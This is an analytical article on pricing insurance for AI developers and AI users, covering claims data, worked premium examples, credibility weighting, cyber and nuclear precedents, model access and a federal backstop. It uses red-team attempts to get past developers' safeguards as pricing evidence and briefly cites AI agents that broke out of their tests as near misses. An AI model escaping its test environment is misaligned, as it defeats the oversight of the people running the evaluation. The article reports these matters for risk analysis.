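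Limits for specialist AI cover reach $25m to $50m per customer, according to CSIS. OpenAI reportedly has about $300m of cover. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5bn settlement itself. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

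### What claims have shown so far

Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer, has AI-related claims worth millions of euros, according to the news site IT-Online. The claims include accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems in vehicles, and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz thinks such cases could cost the insurance industry about $100m in total. Based on its current data, AI would not be among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers.

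Allianz argues that this understates the danger, because insurers record some AI losses as cyber, crime or product claims. Claims data also omit what developers pay out of their own funds, which could include most of a $1.5bn settlement. But some of the growth has little to do with AI systems failing. American shareholders filed 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 up to August. Many allege that a company overstated its AI or failed to disclose AI's effect on its business, and a model of harmful AI behaviour would not predict those lawsuits.

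RAND found that misinformation was the most common type of incident, but lawsuits clustered around intellectual property. An insurer that weighted risks by their frequency in an incident database would therefore prepare for the wrong claims. The insurance filings in RAND's study come from the admitted market, where insurers submit their policy forms to state regulators. Insurers in the surplus lines market, which covers unusual risks, are largely exempt from filing these forms, so the study may miss much specialist cover.

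The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, an average increase of 59% a year. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Martin Eling's study of four databases found annual growth rates from 30% to 62%, and he warned against reading them as estimates of insured loss. Wider use of AI and better reporting would raise the count even if each system became safer.

### Three effects on two developers

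A credible model could change the general price of AI cover, the price differences between customers, and the amount of cover on offer. Suppose developers A and B each want $500m of cover against a catastrophe that would exhaust the full limit. A model estimates the yearly probability at 0.2% for A and 0.4% for B, so the expected yearly losses are $1m and $2m. If the insurer adds a risk load of one tenth of the standard deviation of the yearly loss, the prices before expenses are $3.2m and $5.2m.

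Actual quotes would probably be far higher. Trout (2025) talked to insurers for *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and expects a few of them to cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects hardly any supply much above $500m. Cyber cover usually costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. At 6% of a $500m limit, each developer would pay $30m a year. The same formula gives that premium only if the yearly probability of a full loss is 4%, ten times the model's figure for B. But an insurer that held $500m for this policy alone, and owed investors a 10% return, would need $50m a year whatever the probability of a loss. The quotes therefore seem to reflect the cost of capital more than the expected frequency of losses.

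The next table shows what happens as an underwriter moves from a flat $30m towards the model.

| Weight on the model | Price for A | Price for B | How much more B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.0m | $30.0m | 0% |
| 25% | $23.3m | $23.8m | 2% |
| 50% | $16.6m | $17.6m | 6% |
| 75% | $9.9m | $11.4m | 15% |
| 100% | $3.2m | $5.2m | 60% |

Giving the model half weight cuts the general price by more than 40%, but being safer saves a developer only $1m. A model could therefore change the price of AI insurance substantially and still give developers little reason to become safer.

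The amount of cover depends on capital rules as well as price. Suppose an insurer covers both developers and must hold enough capital to pay its 1-in-250-year loss. The model's combined yearly rate is 0.6%, above the 0.4% threshold, so the insurer must hold $500m. If the true rates are a third of the model's, the combined rate is 0.2% and the same rule requires no capital. An insurer that cannot tell which rate is right will probably ignore the calculated requirement and cap its limit at a sum it could afford to lose.

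### When the insurer can charge the difference

Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way. A's expected loss could then be from $0.33m to $3m, and B's from $0.67m to $6m. These ranges overlap, but the overlap alone does not show whether B should pay more.

The loss estimates for A and B may share some of the same error. If the model uses the wrong number of attackers or the wrong cost for a catastrophe, both estimates change in the same proportion, and B remains twice as risky as A. The insurer can then charge B twice as much as A for expected loss, even though it is unsure of the amount.

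If the errors are independent, the ranking itself is in doubt. Treating the factor of three as a 90% range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 77% chance that B is riskier and a 23% chance that A is. How much of the difference to charge then depends on how much developers really vary. If they are all much alike, a gap between two noisy estimates is probably noise. Actuaries express this as a credibility weight:

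Weight on the estimates = variance between developers ÷ (variance between developers + variance of the error)

Both variances are on the logarithmic scale. The table assumes a market average of $1.41m, halfway between the two estimates on that scale. It leaves out the extra charge for uncertainty, which would raise both figures by the same percentage.

| 90% range of true risk among developers | Weight on the estimates | Expected loss for A | Expected loss for B | Difference |
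|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 either way | 12% | $1.36m | $1.47m | $0.12m |
| A factor of 3 either way | 50% | $1.19m | $1.68m | $0.49m |
| A factor of 10 either way | 81% | $1.07m | $1.88m | $0.81m |

Claims will not reveal which row is right. Over 20 years, A has a 96% chance of no catastrophe and B a 92% chance.

Tests of developers' safeguards might move AI premiums. Suppose specialists make 1,000 attempts to get past each of two developers' safeguards, and succeed 20 times with developer A and 40 times with developer B. The success rate against B is twice the rate against A, with a 95% range for the ratio of 1.2 to 3.4, so B's safeguards are almost certainly weaker. With 100 attempts each, and 2 and 4 successes, the range would be 0.4 to 11, which is too wide to show which developer was safer. The larger test justifies a price difference if catastrophes become more likely in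 proportion to these failures, and if the attempts resemble real ones.

Competition limits what the insurer can do with this knowledge. If it charges A $3.2m and B $5.2m while a rival charges both developers $4.2m, A will choose the first insurer and B the rival. The first insurer benefits if it has ranked their risks correctly. If it hasn't, it has given its lower price to the riskier developer, and with only a handful of frontier developers to insure, its pricing errors are unlikely to average out.

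### Can insurers price one company's AI risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurers to set AI premiums by company size and industry, as most cyber insurers do. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss expanding cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would find the best defences and reward companies for adopting them. Insurers instead relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if its old accounts lacked it, so a company that spent more on security saw little change in its premium.

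*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) argues that insurers often lack evidence about which safeguards work, even from their own claims. Lawyers who manage the response to a breach may prefer not to record which defences were in place, since an opponent could use the record in court. Brokers and customers also push for light assessments, and an insurer that insists on a thorough one may lose the sale.

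Trout accepts much of this but replies that premiums based on size and sector can still limit how much risky activity takes place, even if they do not reward care. Suppose one developer's AI agents cause $8,000 of expected loss per million tasks and another's cause $16,000, and an insurer charges both $12,000. Both developers will drop uses that earn less than $12,000 per million tasks. The careless developer will therefore drop some uses that do more harm than good, but keep others that earn between $12,000 and $16,000. The careful developer will give up uses that earn between $8,000 and $12,000, even though they are worth more than the harm they cause. The flat charge is better than no charge, but it penalises the safer company.

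The effect also depends on the size of the premium. Trout proposes that frontier developers be required to carry about $2bn of cover for specified catastrophes. A premium of 6% to 10% of that limit would be $120m to $200m a year, which he says the major developers could afford. A premium they can easily afford may not slow them much unless it rises with each additional use or release.

Trout also defends insurers' record. He takes cyber insurers' loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya, as a sign that they had allowed for such attacks, but by his own guideline a ratio below 40% suggests overpricing. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. CyberCube reported a 30-point rise for 2019, however, which suggests that losses began to worsen earlier.

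His nuclear example is stronger. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. The risk load in the premiums may explain part of this accuracy. But American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers, inspects each plant and adds a surcharge for weaker engineering, and its ratings correlate with the safety regulator's reports. The pool thus distinguishes between individual customers despite having hardly any losses to learn from, which Schwarcz and Wolff consider extraordinarily difficult in AI insurance.

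The nuclear pool had a monopoly on certain compulsory cover, so no customer could leave for an insurer that asked fewer questions. The plants its inspectors examined also changed slowly. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout, who completed the research before joining AIUC, recommends that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could borrow the developers' engineers and pay for shared safety research. In proposing this, he grants much of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, because he relies on changing the market rather than on ordinary competition to produce accurate prices.

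Insurers can more easily distinguish the risks of companies that merely use AI. Suppose two firms each answer a million customer questions a year, and one gives a costly wrong answer to 1 in 10,000 and the other to 2 in 10,000. The first will make about 100 such errors a year and the second about 200, so the difference should show within months. Insurers could set their premiums accordingly without modeling catastrophes, provided neither firm replaces its system in the meantime.

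### Access to the models

Gallagher Re objects that underwriters cannot obtain the tests they need. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, says in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems would fail together. Developers may also train a model on material from the benchmarks, which raises its score without making it more reliable.

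High scores leave little room to distinguish customers. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) cites scores from Gallagher Re's report of about 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of science questions and about 98% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a programming test. Better tests need not cost much. Running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, while the modelled prices for A and B differ by $1.9m. Measuring rare failures would cost more because it takes far more runs.

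Gallagher Re's second complaint is about models that only selected partners can use, such as Claude Mythos Preview. Pocock argues that nobody can meaningfully price a model without independent evaluation, and that insurers will charge for uncertainty instead. But the UK government's AI Security Institute did evaluate Mythos, and Gallagher Re's report uses its findings. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, performed comparably on the same cyber tests. Restricted access therefore hinders estimates of the general danger of AI-assisted attacks less than it hinders comparisons of A's and B's safeguards, which require the same tests on both.

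CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify companies' AI controls against auditable standards. A verifier could examine a restricted model under a confidentiality agreement and give insurers the result. This would address what CSIS calls the most fundamental problem, that insurers cannot see which models customers run or whether the promised controls exist. CSIS claims that verification would turn AI underwriting "from guesswork into engineering". Verification would help insurers rank A and B, but it would not establish whether A's yearly probability was 0.2% or 2%, because a verifier can confirm that a safeguard works without knowing how often attackers will try to defeat it. CSIS separately proposes a national database of AI incidents to improve estimates of frequency and cost.

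### How a backstop would change the example

CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a staged, layered federal backstop for AI losses that are too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover. The proposal follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required nuclear operators to carry insurance and arranged government support for losses above that coverage.

Suppose the insurer pays the first $100m of a loss, and the government pays 80% of the rest and charges nothing in advance, as under the terrorism backstop. The insurer's share of the $500m catastrophe falls to $180m, and the government pays the other $320m. The last row of the table assumes instead that the government charges each developer the modelled expected loss on that $320m.

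| Arrangement | Total charge for A | Total charge for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $3.2m | $5.2m | $1.9m |
| Free backstop | $1.2m | $1.9m | $0.7m |
| Backstop with a modelled charge | $1.8m | $3.1m | $1.3m |

The free backstop removes almost two thirds of the reward for being the safer developer. It also reduces the value of a better model. If testing both developers costs $1m a year, the insurer can justify the expense when the difference is $1.9m, as in the top row, but not when it is $0.7m, as in the middle row. Trout similarly warns that a badly designed backstop would weaken the incentive to take care. He suggests that prediction markets might help the government set its charges, but says they need considerable work first.

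On the other hand, an insurer willing to lose $500m in the worst case could cover only one developer without the backstop and two with it. The government would also take most of the extreme losses, where models are least reliable. Insurers might then trust a model for the part they keep, and charge for differences in risk that a large risk load would otherwise have hidden. This benefit depends on data for smaller losses. In the example every loss is $500m, so the backstop reduces the insurer's share but not the uncertainty about how often losses occur.

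### The five tests applied to AI

The first test is whether independent models agree. There is little to compare for AI yet apart from the framework by Laux and colleagues, and Trout and colleagues still list formal catastrophe scenarios and accumulation models as things the industry needs to build. Even for cyber catastrophes, published estimates from 2014 to 2023 run from £20bn of insured loss to $1.1tn of economic loss. Trout thinks that different definitions explain much of that range, and that the rest may be no more than a factor of ten. A factor of ten would turn A's expected loss of $1m into $10m.

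Checks against outcomes are most feasible for narrow cover of an AI model's performance. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against AI models becoming less accurate as conditions change, so it has eight years of results for that peril. For a $500m catastrophe, the only evidence is near misses, such as the agents that broke out of their tests, and there is no reliable count of the tests without a breach.

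Estimates for frontier developers are also unstable. Dividing the two developers' rates by three cut the required capital from $500m to zero, and current evidence doesn't rule out either set of rates. A building's frame stays the same for decades, but a new model release can make last quarter's test results obsolete.

Models are better at separating safer from less safe policyholders among AI users than among AI developers. An insurer can test a customer-service system on thousands of typical questions and check its error rate against later claims. For developers, the insurer has to test each company's safeguards with comparable attacks, and it needs evidence that those safeguards affect the chance of a catastrophe.

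Regulators and providers of capital have mostly accepted exclusions and low limits. Regulators have approved most requests to remove AI from general policies, and Trout expects insurers not to offer limits much above $500m, even for premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit. A reinsurer that accepted the two-developer model's estimates would offer the same cover for about 1% of the limit or less and could undercut all such quotes, but none is yet known to have done so.
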